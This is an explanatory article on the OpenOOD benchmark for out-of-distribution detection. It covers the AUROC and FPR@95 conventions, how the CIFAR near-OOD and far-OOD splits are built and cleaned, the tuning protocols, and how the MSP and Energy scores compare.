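# The OpenOOD Benchmark: Near and Far Out-of-Distribution Splits and the Comparison of MSP, Energy, ODIN and KNN

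## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. OpenOOD is a public benchmark and codebase for the task. Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *OpenOOD* (2022) with 35 methods, some from neighbouring fields. Zhang, Yang and colleagues rebuilt it in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) with stricter rules and larger datasets.

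CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on it has one output for each class and none for "something else", so it will label a picture of an apple as a frog, a truck or another of the ten classes. More training on the same classes will not help. A warning next to the label that the picture probably belongs to no known class would help, because the system around the classifier could then discard the label or call a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies, and the more serious one of a self-driving car that meets a scene unlike anything in its training data and should hand control to the driver.

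### What counts as out-of-distribution

Images from the classes a classifier learned are in-distribution (ID), and images from any other class are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, new photographs of the same ten classes are ID. A photograph can also depart from the training distribution without showing a new class, so the field distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift. Semantic shift changes what an image shows, so that its true class is not among the known ones. Covariate shift changes how an image looks (blur, style, source) and can leave its class unchanged. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, which uses probability distributions over images $X$ and labels $Y$, covariate shift alters only $P(X)$, while semantic shift alters $P(Y)$ and therefore also $P(X)$.

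Standard OOD detection targets semantic shift. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog, so the image stays ID and a detector that flags it is wrong. Whether blur should count as OOD depends on what the classifier is for. In their survey, Yang and colleagues also define OOD samples as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and they accept that a developer working in medical imaging may reasonably want to reject anything that departs from the training data, including blurry images.

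*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes, which is useful because much test data differs from the training data along both. An apple photographed in the same style as the CIFAR-10 images differs from them only in meaning. A white handwritten digit on a black background also differs in nearly everything else, so a detector could catch it from the background alone. OpenOOD therefore sorts its OOD datasets into near-OOD, which resemble the ID images in content and style, and far-OOD, which differ more.

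Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for any share $\delta$ below 100%, some region of image–label pairs holds more than $\delta$ of the OOD probability and a vanishing amount of the ID probability. Loosely, the two distributions do not overlap. A car is OOD for an animal classifier because a picture of a car labeled "car" has no probability under the ID distribution. In practice, nobody computes these regions for photographs, and benchmark builders compare class lists and remove images that overlap.

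Open-set recognition has the same goal as OOD detection but is tested differently. Its tests usually split the classes of one dataset. For example, a model trains on six CIFAR-10 classes, and the other four are treated as unknown. In OOD detection tests, the model trains on all the classes in one dataset, and the unknown images come from other datasets.

### From the network's output to a score

Most of a classifier's layers serve to reduce the image to a vector, the penultimate features. A last linear layer converts that vector into logits, which are raw numbers, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

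$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_i$ becomes the label, and people commonly read that largest probability as the classifier's confidence.

Taken literally, the classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an image belongs to one of its classes. The ten probabilities add up to 100% for an apple just as they do for a dog, and the exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences between logits. A class whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about twenty times the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, which belong to none of its classes.

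But they also found that ID images tend to get even higher confidence. A random ID image from CIFAR-10 got higher confidence than a random scene photograph about 95% of the time. Confidence can therefore work well for ranking images even when it is misleading as a probability, and most later methods rely on this. The paper's method, maximum softmax probability (MSP), remains the baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

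A detector consists of a score and a threshold. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the score $S(x)$ measures how OOD an image $x$ appears, and the detector flags the image when $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where the user picks the threshold $\lambda$ to suit the application. High confidence suggests that an image is ID, so a confidence score must be negated to serve as $S(x)$. A score can use any stage of the network. MSP uses the softmax output, the energy score uses the logits, and KNN uses the penultimate features. ODIN slightly alters the image before computing a softmax score.

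MSP, Energy, ODIN and KNN are all post-hoc scores, meaning that they can be computed from an already trained classifier. OpenOOD calls the code that computes them a postprocessor. Post-hoc scores are practical because retraining a large network takes a lot of compute. They can be added to an existing system without changing its predicted labels. In the v1.5 results, the CIFAR-10 classifiers keep their average accuracy of 95.06% whichever post-hoc score is used.

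Other methods change how the network is trained. LogitNorm keeps the vector of logits at a constant length during training. Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training data and trains the network to assign similar probabilities to all classes on them. Such methods can detect more OOD images, but they produce a different classifier, which is sometimes less accurate. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 91.16% under CSI, which trains the network by contrasting images with one another.

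### Measuring a detector

Plain accuracy does not work well as a measure, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The usual measures look at the two groups separately, and eight images are enough to show how. Suppose the score is the classifier's confidence:

| Group | Confidence of each image |
|---|---|
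| ID | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.97, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

**AUROC** is the probability that a random ID image is scored as more in-distribution than a random OOD image. Four ID and four OOD images make 16 pairs. The ID image at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD images. Those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than three, all but the OOD image at 0.97, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 12/16 = 75%. An uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. On a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves call debatable, 75% counts as "fair".

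AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold drops step by step from the top. The area under the resulting staircase is again 75%. AUROC is popular mainly because it uses every threshold, so nobody has to choose one.

**FPR@95** (false positive rate at 95%) uses a fixed threshold. It is the error rate on one group when the threshold catches 95% of the other, and the name is used whichever group is held at 95%. With only four images in a group, reaching 95% requires catching all four. To accept every ID image, the detector must accept any score of 0.60 or above, which lets in the OOD images at 0.97 and 0.70, or 50% of them. To catch every OOD image instead, the detector must flag every score up to and including 0.97, which also flags the ID images at 0.95,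 0.90 and 0.60, or 75% of them.

**AUPR**, the area under the precision–recall curve, also requires choosing one group as the positive class. Recall is the share of that group that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its finds that belong to the group. In the example, with ID as the positive class, accepting every image that scores 0.60 or above finds all four ID images but also includes two OOD images, so recall is 100% and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Precision depends on how common each group is. If every OOD image appeared ten times, this precision would drop to 4/24, or 17%, while AUROC and both versions of FPR@95 would stay the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported AUPR with each group as the positive class, alongside the value for a random detector. For CIFAR-10 against scenes, AUPR was 89% with ID as positive (33% for a random detector) and 97% with OOD as positive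 (67% for a random detector).

Zhang and colleagues also say that a detector should ideally minimise the open space risk, which is the OOD probability it accepts divided by the total probability it accepts. In the example, a threshold at 0.60 gives a risk of 2/6. A threshold above 0.97 gives zero, because only the ID image at 0.99 is accepted, but the detector then rejects three quarters of the ID images. Minimising the risk alone therefore favours detectors that reject too much, so a useful measure has to count both accepted OOD images and rejected ID images.

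### Two meanings of FPR@95

The two versions of FPR@95 matter because OpenOOD has used both. Yang and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, treat ID images as positive. Zhang and colleagues, in the v1.5 paper, treat OOD images as positive, which they describe as following the convention in machine learning and earlier work on OOD detection. Here is the eight-image example under each convention, with AUPR computed by averaging the precision at each positive image:

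| | ID as positive (2022) | OOD as positive (v1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold must | accept 95% of ID images | flag 95% of OOD images |
| FPR@95 counts | OOD images accepted | ID images flagged |
| FPR@95 | 50% | 75% |
| AUPR | 77% | 83% |
| AUROC | 75% | 75% |

AUROC stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that the swap also flips the sign of the score, and the probability that $S > E$ equals the probability that $-E > -S$.

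In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) sorted papers by whether they treat OOD or ID as positive. They found both conventions in wide use, along with some papers that never state theirs. They warn that the FPR@95 in the 2022 OpenOOD paper and the one in the paper on ViM, another post-hoc method, are different metrics. An FPR@95 copied from one paper into another's table may therefore measure the opposite error. Researchers also disagree about which convention Hendrycks and Gimpel used. Zhang and colleagues cite them for treating OOD as positive, whereas Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper among those that treat ID as positive.

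The conventions also use different images to set the threshold. With ID as positive, the ID images alone determine it, so it is the same for every OOD dataset, whereas with OOD as positive, each OOD dataset gets its own threshold. If a second OOD dataset in the example had no image scoring above 0.50, the threshold would drop from just above 0.97 to just above 0.50, and the share of ID images flagged would fall from 75% to zero. No deployed system can make that adjustment, because nobody knows in advance which kind of OOD image will arrive.

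For these reasons, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue for using one threshold across all OOD datasets. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with the ODIN score, setting the threshold to flag 5% of the ID images. With that threshold, the detector missed 4.30% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects, and 50.92% of those from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

They also criticize AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector whose ID and OOD scores lie far apart gets the same 100% as one whose groups almost touch, although a small error in placing the threshold would cause misclassifications only in the second. Their alternative averages both error rates over all thresholds, but they acknowledge that merely rescaling the scores changes the result. Rescaling does not affect AUROC, which remains the main measure in both OpenOOD papers.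 AUROC is a fair way to compare rankings, but a user who needs a working threshold also needs other measures.

### Why researchers wanted a shared benchmark

Shared metrics alone would not have made results comparable, because papers also differed in what they tested on. Yang and colleagues complained in 2022 that some methods were reported only on datasets where they did well, and that image preprocessing varied between papers even on the same benchmark. Some tests were also so easy that scores exceeded 99%, and a gain from 99.2% to 99.4% means little.

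Zhang and colleagues then surveyed the evaluation settings of more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They charted which OOD datasets each paper paired with which ID dataset and found no consistent pattern. Several papers used image sets with visible resizing artefacts, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the image shows. The inconsistency continued after the first OpenOOD release.

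They also describe training a model or tuning its settings on test OOD data as pervasive, though it breaks a basic rule of machine learning, and they give ODIN as one example. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, held out 1,000 images from each OOD test dataset, tried ten values of one setting and 21 of another on them, and kept the pair with the lowest error before testing on the remaining images. Because the tuning and test images came from the same source, the detector was in effect fitted to the kind of OOD data it was then tested on. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning made little difference, but scores tuned separately for each dataset are not enough to check this. OpenOOD v1.5 tunes every post-hoc method on separate OOD validation images, whose classes do not appear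 in the OOD test sets.

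## How the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benchmarks are built and run

To evaluate a post-hoc score with OpenOOD, a researcher starts with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The researcher tunes the score's settings on a small set of validation images, computes the score for every ID and OOD test image, and calculates one AUROC for each OOD dataset. Papers usually quote the average AUROC over the near-OOD datasets and the average over the far-OOD datasets. In v1.5, Zhang and colleagues fixed the images and the standard training settings, so that results from papers that use them can be compared directly.

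### The images a detector should accept

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. Zhang and colleagues train the classifier on all 50,000 training images and split the test images into an ID test set of 9,000 and an ID validation set of 1,000. Both sets contain the ten classes in equal numbers, according to *TULiP* (2025), a paper on estimating a classifier's uncertainty that uses the same split. Each class therefore has 900 test images and 100 validation images.

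CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, so its classifier is trained on 500 images per class rather than 5,000. The split is again 50,000 training, 9,000 test and 1,000 validation images. The two datasets share no classes, so each can serve as an OOD test set for the other.

OpenOOD takes its validation images from the test set, which leaves the training set whole. Anyone can therefore evaluate an existing CIFAR classifier trained on the usual 50,000 images without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues mention the same benefit for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection.

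### The images it should reject

Both benchmarks use Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset as near-OOD, and the same four datasets as far-OOD. The table gives the size of each source set and how many images the benchmark builders removed for showing an ID class.

| Group | Dataset | Content | Images before cleaning | Removed for CIFAR-10 | Removed for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10 | objects and animals | 10,000 | none | none |
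| Near | Tiny ImageNet | objects and animals | 10,000 | 1,203 | 2,502 |
| Far | MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | none | none |
| Far | SVHN | house numbers | 26,032 | none | none |
| Far | Textures | surfaces and patterns | 5,640 | none | none |
| Far | Places365 | scenes | 36,500 | 1,305 | 1,305 or 2,727 |

Zhang and colleagues don't give an image count for MNIST, so the figure here is the size of its standard test set. *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark for classifiers that learn new classes over time, follows OpenOOD and lists the same number.

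The CIFAR benchmarks divide OOD datasets into near and far by what their images show. Near-OOD images show individual objects, such as apples and bottles, just as the ID images show individual animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also differ very little in style because both are subsets of Tiny Images, an older collection of small pictures. Far-OOD images show digits, patterns or whole scenes, so they are generally easier to detect.

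### Removing images of known classes

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and some of them fall within CIFAR-10 classes. Six are dog breeds, including golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, and three are kinds of cat. If a benchmark treated all of Tiny ImageNet as OOD, it would count an error when a detector correctly accepted a golden retriever as a dog.

OpenOOD's data cleaning comes from *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021). They first marked every image in an overlapping class as ID. They then searched the remaining classes by hand for individual images that also show an ID class, because a photograph labeled as furniture may also show a cat. For CIFAR-10, they found 1,207 such images in Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 in Places365. For CIFAR-100, which has more classes that can overlap, they found 2,502 and 2,727, respectively.

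They kept these images and counted them as ID, whereas OpenOOD removes them. In their test of ODIN with CIFAR-10 as ID, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell from 99.8% to 88.8% under the new labels. The relabelling probably explains only about half of that fall. A detector that separates CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly, but ranks the Tiny ImageNet images at random among themselves, would still score about 94% under the new labels. They may therefore also have prepared the images differently. Even so, ODIN's near-perfect score under the old labels came partly from separating images of the same class, such as dogs, by which dataset they came from.

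*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a different way to remove overlapping classes, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Its rule drops a Tiny ImageNet class if the class matches a CIFAR-100 class or falls under one, as bullet train falls under train. That removes 42 of the 200 classes. At 50 test images per class, this would be 2,100 images, about 400 fewer than the two-step method removes. Part of the difference may come from the single images that the two-step method removes, since the WordNet rule removes only whole classes.

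The published counts of Tiny ImageNet images removed for CIFAR-10 differ by four, too few to matter. Zhang and colleagues report 1,203, while the 2021 paper and the first OpenOOD paper both give 1,207.

The disagreement over Places365 is larger. In the 2022 OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues report removing 1,305 images for both benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues write that CIFAR-100 has the same far-OOD group as CIFAR-10. If this is literally true, between 1,422 and 2,727 images of CIFAR-100 classes remain in the OOD test set, or 4% to 8% of it, and detectors would lose points for correctly accepting them. But *OpenCIL* lists 33,773 Places365 images for CIFAR-100, exactly the number left after removing 2,727 from 36,500. The benchmark's files may therefore exclude all 2,727 images, even though the papers describe removing only 1,305.

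### Preparing the images

The OOD images come in many sizes, but the CIFAR classifiers take 32 × 32-pixel images. OpenOOD's evaluation code resizes each image until its shorter side has the required length, then cuts a square from the centre. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, documents this procedure for networks that take 224 × 224 images. At CIFAR's size, a 640 × 480 photograph shrinks to about 43 × 32, and the crop then removes a quarter of its width. A 28 × 28 MNIST digit is enlarged slightly to 32 × 32.

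The code also normalises each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It uses the ID dataset's mean and standard deviation for every image, ID or OOD.

Zhang and colleagues exclude LSUN-R and TIN-R, two older test sets with obvious artefacts. But the standard procedure shrinks photographs from Tiny ImageNet, Textures and Places365 while leaving the CIFAR images at their original size, so fainter traces of resizing may remain.

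### Training the classifiers

The classifier is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network whose shortcut connections let information skip some of the layers. It trains with the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows quickly as $p_y$ approaches zero. It covers the known classes only, so nothing in the training concerns OOD images.

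Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the network's weights after each batch of 128 images. Training lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training images), or about 39,000 adjustments. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve, reaching about 0.05 halfway through. The momentum is 0.9, and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, is 0.0005. Random flips and crops vary the training images slightly.

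Zhang and colleagues train three classifiers on each dataset. Their average accuracy is 95.06% on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.30 points) and 77.25% on CIFAR-100 (standard deviation 0.10 points), which means roughly 440 and 2,050 errors on 9,000 test images. The misclassified images still count as ID, so flagging one lowers the detector's AUROC, even though a user might have wanted the warning.

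All the post-hoc scores use the same three publicly available networks, so KNN cannot beat MSP just by having a better classifier. The ± values in the v1.5 tables are standard deviations across these networks. They reflect chance in training but not in the choice of test images, and with only three networks they are rough estimates.

### Tuning on held-out images

MSP has no settings to tune, but ODIN has a temperature and the size of its change to the image, and KNN has the number of neighbors $k$. OpenOOD can choose these settings by automatic parameter search, which the code calls APS mode. The search tries each setting in a preset list, computes the AUROC for separating ID from OOD validation images, and keeps the setting with the highest AUROC for the final test.

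According to the OpenOOD (2022) README, this search is off by default. Two researchers can therefore report different numbers for the same method on the same classifier if one uses the default settings and the other uses searched settings.

Both CIFAR benchmarks use the same 1,000 OOD validation images, which come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes. After these classes are held out and the overlapping images are removed, about 7,800 Tiny ImageNet images remain for testing CIFAR-10 classifiers and about 6,500 for CIFAR-100 classifiers. *OpenCIL* lists 7,498 for CIFAR-100, which is the number left after removing only the overlapping images, so some work that follows OpenOOD does not hold out the validation classes.

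The validation classes differ from the test classes, but the validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, as do those in one of the two near-OOD test sets. Both sets show the same kinds of objects, photographed in the same style and shrunk in the same way. A setting that separates CIFAR-10 from the 20 validation classes will probably also separate it from the other Tiny ImageNet classes, but the search does not test whether it works on handwritten digits. This may favour near-OOD results over far-OOD results. It may also favour methods with settings to tune over MSP, which has none.

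The advantage is probably small for a method with one or two settings, since so few numbers can hold little information about Tiny ImageNet. It is certainly much smaller than in the original ODIN experiments, where the tuning images came from each test dataset in turn. The search can also pick a poor setting by chance. With 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution images, an AUROC near 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Settings compared on the same images share much of that error, but the choice between two nearly tied settings is still partly luck.

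The ImageNet benchmarks take their OOD validation images from OpenImage-O, which is in their far-OOD group, whereas the CIFAR benchmarks take theirs from the near-OOD group. This difference may partly explain why a method tunes well on one and badly on the other.

### From AUROCs to group averages

The detector now scores the 9,000 ID test images and all the OOD test images. Each OOD dataset gets its own AUROC against the same ID images, and Zhang and colleagues report the plain mean for each group. For far-OOD, this is

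$$A_{\text{far}} = \frac{A_{\text{MNIST}} + A_{\text{SVHN}} + A_{\text{Textures}} + A_{\text{Places365}}}{4}$$

An alternative would be to pool all the far-OOD images and compute a single AUROC. Since the ID images are the same each time, the pooled value equals a mean weighted by size:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_d n_d A_d}{\sum_d n_d}$$

where $n_d$ is the number of images in dataset $d$. The two methods give the datasets very different influence, as the CIFAR-10 benchmark shows:

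| Far-OOD dataset | Images | Weight in the plain mean | Weight if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 25% | 13% |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 25% | 34% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 25% | 7% |
| Places365 | 35,195 | 25% | 46% |

The far-OOD average weights its four datasets equally, so a method that gains 4 points on Textures alone gains 1 point in the average. If the images were pooled, it would gain only 0.3 points. Equal weighting is defensible because the sizes of these datasets are unrelated to how often a deployed classifier would meet such images. But it also means that half of the average comes from images of digits, since both MNIST and SVHN consist of them.

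Results from pytorch-ood, a separate software library for OOD detection, show the effect on real scores. Its documentation gives the AUROC of MSP for a CIFAR-10 classifier on the six OOD datasets of the first OpenOOD version, which had FashionMNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, in place of SVHN:

| Group | Dataset | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Near | CIFAR-100 | 87.83% |
| Near | Tiny ImageNet | 87.06% |
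| Far | MNIST | 92.66% |
| Far | FashionMNIST | 94.95% |
| Far | Textures | 88.51% |
| Far | Places365 | 88.24% |

The unweighted far-OOD mean is 91.1%. Weighting by dataset size lowers it to 90.1%, because Places365 is the largest and hardest set. Without FashionMNIST, the mean of the other three is 89.8%. The near-OOD mean is 87.4% with or without weighting, since its two datasets have similar sizes and scores.

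MSP scores an average of 3.6 points higher on far-OOD than on near-OOD datasets, mostly because of two of the four far-OOD datasets. On the other two, Textures and Places365, it scores only about a point higher than on the near-OOD datasets. This difference is lost in the far-OOD average, which would be the same for a detector that scored 91.1% on all four. Zhang and colleagues publish the values for each dataset in an online spreadsheet, which is more useful for comparing methods with similar averages.

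AUPR would be harder to average across datasets than AUROC. In the same pytorch-ood results, MSP has almost the same AUROC on Textures and Places365, but its AUPR with OOD images as the positive class is 78.50% on Textures and 95.61% on Places365, mostly because Places365 has six times as many images.

### Outlier images for training

Zhang and colleagues assembled a training set called TIN-597 for outlier exposure and other methods that train on OOD images. They started with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, and removed the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They then used WordNet to find and remove 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. None of the remaining 597 classes appears in the OOD test data.

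MSP, Energy, ODIN and KNN do not use TIN-597 when they run on the standard classifiers. Results from methods that do use it are still informative about the tuning data, because both TIN-597 and the tuning data share their source with Tiny ImageNet but have different classes from it. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure, which uses TIN-597, reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, 8 points above MSP and the best result in the v1.5 table. Its far-OOD AUROC is 81.41%, under 4 points above MSP and well below RotPred's 88.40%. RotPred learns to predict how far an image has been rotated and uses no outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's near-OOD result to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet.

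Separating the classes therefore does not remove the advantage of a shared source. This advantage should also improve the near-OOD results of tuned post-hoc scores, but much less, because choosing a value of $k$ offers far less opportunity to exploit it than training a network on hundreds of thousands of images.

### From v1 to v1.5

Yang and colleagues presented the first full version, v1, in October 2022. Zhang and colleagues released v1.5 in June 2023, and a journal published their paper in 2024. The changes affect most parts of the CIFAR benchmarks:

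| | v1 | v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per method | one | three |
| Far-OOD datasets | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, Places365 | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| Outlier training images | the whole Tiny ImageNet training set | TIN-597 |
| Classes of outlier, validation and test images | could overlap | never overlap |

In the 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues named the single run as the main weakness of their results and attributed it to limited computing power. With one run, a reader cannot tell whether a half-point lead would remain after retraining. Yang and colleagues also limited their tuning to the five most common values of a setting.

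The old outlier set had two faults with opposite effects. It contained the same classes as the Tiny ImageNet test images, so a network could train on the classes it would later have to reject. Zhang and colleagues write that this turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification. The set also contained cats and dogs, so outlier exposure trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be less confident on two of its own classes. In v1, outlier exposure did worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10, which suggests the second fault mattered more for that method.

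The far-OOD groups differ between v1 and v1.5, so their far-OOD averages are not comparable, even for the same scoring method on the same classifier. The label "OpenOOD" alone does not identify which group a paper used. The pytorch-ood documentation for its CIFAR-10 OpenOOD benchmark shows results with FashionMNIST in one version and lists SVHN in another.

### The evaluator, the leaderboard and the state of the project in 2026

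OpenOOD v1.5 added an evaluator that runs the whole test in a few lines of code. The user supplies a trained network and names the ID dataset and the postprocessor. The evaluator then downloads the benchmark images, computes the scores and returns the metrics. Researchers who also want to train networks can reproduce the training runs with the project's configuration files.

OpenOOD's official leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet benchmarks. To add a method, a researcher opens an issue in the code repository and fills in a template. The evaluator puts all the test images on the researcher's own computer, so the software cannot prevent tuning on them. Whether researchers follow the rule against such tuning depends on their honesty and on other people rerunning the code.

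As of June 2026, v1.5 was still the latest release. Zhang and colleagues had planned a v2 that would extend beyond image classification to tasks such as object detection and language processing. The README in Yang and colleagues' repository still contains an invitation to help build v2.0, which would cover text and vision-language models, but the developers have commented it out, so it does not appear on the page.

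The repository now lists more than 60 methods, up from 40 in the v1.5 paper, including post-hoc scores newer than any in the paper. The CIFAR benchmarks still list the same near-OOD and far-OOD datasets as in 2023.

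## MSP and Energy: scores computed from the logits

MSP and Energy use only the logits, which the classifier already computes for every image. Neither requires stored training images or a second pass through the network, so both add almost no computation. They differ in how they reduce the logits to a single number, and this determines which unfamiliar images each method fails to detect.

### The formulas

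Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the logits, with $K = 10$ for CIFAR-10 and $K = 100$ for CIFAR-100. Written so that a higher value means more in-distribution, MSP, the maximum logit and Energy are

$$C_{\text{MSP}} = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad C_{\text{max}} = \max_i z_i, \qquad C_{\text{energy}} = T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. MSP is the largest softmax probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit, which skips the softmax; OpenOOD labels it MLS. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the Energy score, which OpenOOD labels EBO. With $T = 1$ it is the log of the summed exponentials, or log-sum-exp for short.

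As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, Energy approaches the maximum logit. As $T$ grows very large, Energy approaches the mean of the logits plus a constant, so the top class has little influence on the score. Liu and colleagues raised $T$ from 1 to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, found that the error rate rose, and recommended $T = 1$, which is also the usual setting in OpenOOD. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 ImageNet classifiers that follows OpenOOD's tuning protocol, lists no settings to tune for MSP, the maximum logit or Energy.

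The sign of these scores varies between papers and software libraries. Liu and colleagues define the energy of an image as $E(x) = -C_{\text{energy}}$, so familiar images have low energy, as stable states do in physics. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where a higher $S(x)$ means more OOD, $S(x)$ equals $E(x)$ for Energy and $-C_{\text{MSP}}$ for MSP. In the 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues give ID images the higher scores. The energy function in the pytorch-ood library (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.energy*) returns the negative log-sum-exp, while the one in the detectors library returns the positive. Mixing up the signs turns an AUROC of 91% into 9%, so the error is easy to notice.

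### How the scores are related

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows what the softmax removes. The top class has the largest logit, $z_{\max}$, so

$$\log C_{\text{MSP}} = \log \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

With $T = 1$, log MSP is therefore the maximum logit minus Energy. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit raises both terms by $c$, and the constant cancels. MSP stays the same, while the maximum logit and Energy both rise by $c$. Three sets of logits for a classifier with three classes show the consequences:

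| Case | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 10 | 10.01 |
| B | 6, 1, 1 | 0.987 | 6 | 6.01 |
| C | 7, 7, 1 | 0.499 | 7 | 7.69 |

Case B is case A with 4 subtracted from every logit. MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, so A and B have the same MSP score, but their energy scores differ by 4. MSP ranks B far above C because one class clearly wins in B, whereas two classes tie in C. Energy ranks C above B because C's top logits are higher.

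The same equation can be rearranged to give Energy in terms of the other two scores:

$$C_{\text{energy}} = z_{\max} - \log C_{\text{MSP}}$$

Since MSP is at most 1, the second term is never negative, and it grows as the classifier becomes less confident. If two images have the same maximum logit, Energy ranks the one with the *lower* softmax confidence as more in-distribution. This happens because Energy adds up evidence for all the classes, and an image with two strong logits has more of it than an image with one.

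The extra term is small, though. MSP is never below $1/K$, so the term is at most $\log K$, or 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. On CIFAR-10, Energy and the maximum logit can rank two images differently only if their top logits are within 2.3 of each other. The two scores are nearly interchangeable there, and their average AUROCs in the v1.5 results differ by about a tenth of a point.

### The case for Energy

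Liu and colleagues argue that MSP is a biased score. Familiar images tend to have both a high maximum logit and a high log-sum-exp. The log of MSP is the first minus the second, so it discards the overall level they share. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an SVHN house number 0.99, but the Energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

In this example, Energy gives a wider margin than MSP, which makes it easier to place a threshold. Both scores rank the CIFAR-10 image first, so this pair would add the same amount to the AUROC of each.

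Their theoretical argument is that Energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. In an energy-based model, the density of an input is $e^{-E(x)}$ divided by a constant that is the same for every input, so low energy means high density. Liu and colleagues add that training lowers the energy of ID images, because the cross-entropy loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

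and reducing it raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the log-sum-exp.

The loss alone cannot make the energy match the density of real images. Adding a separate random constant for each image to all of that image's logits would leave the softmax probabilities, labels and loss unchanged but make the energies meaningless. Any information the energy provides about an image must therefore also depend on how the network is built and trained.

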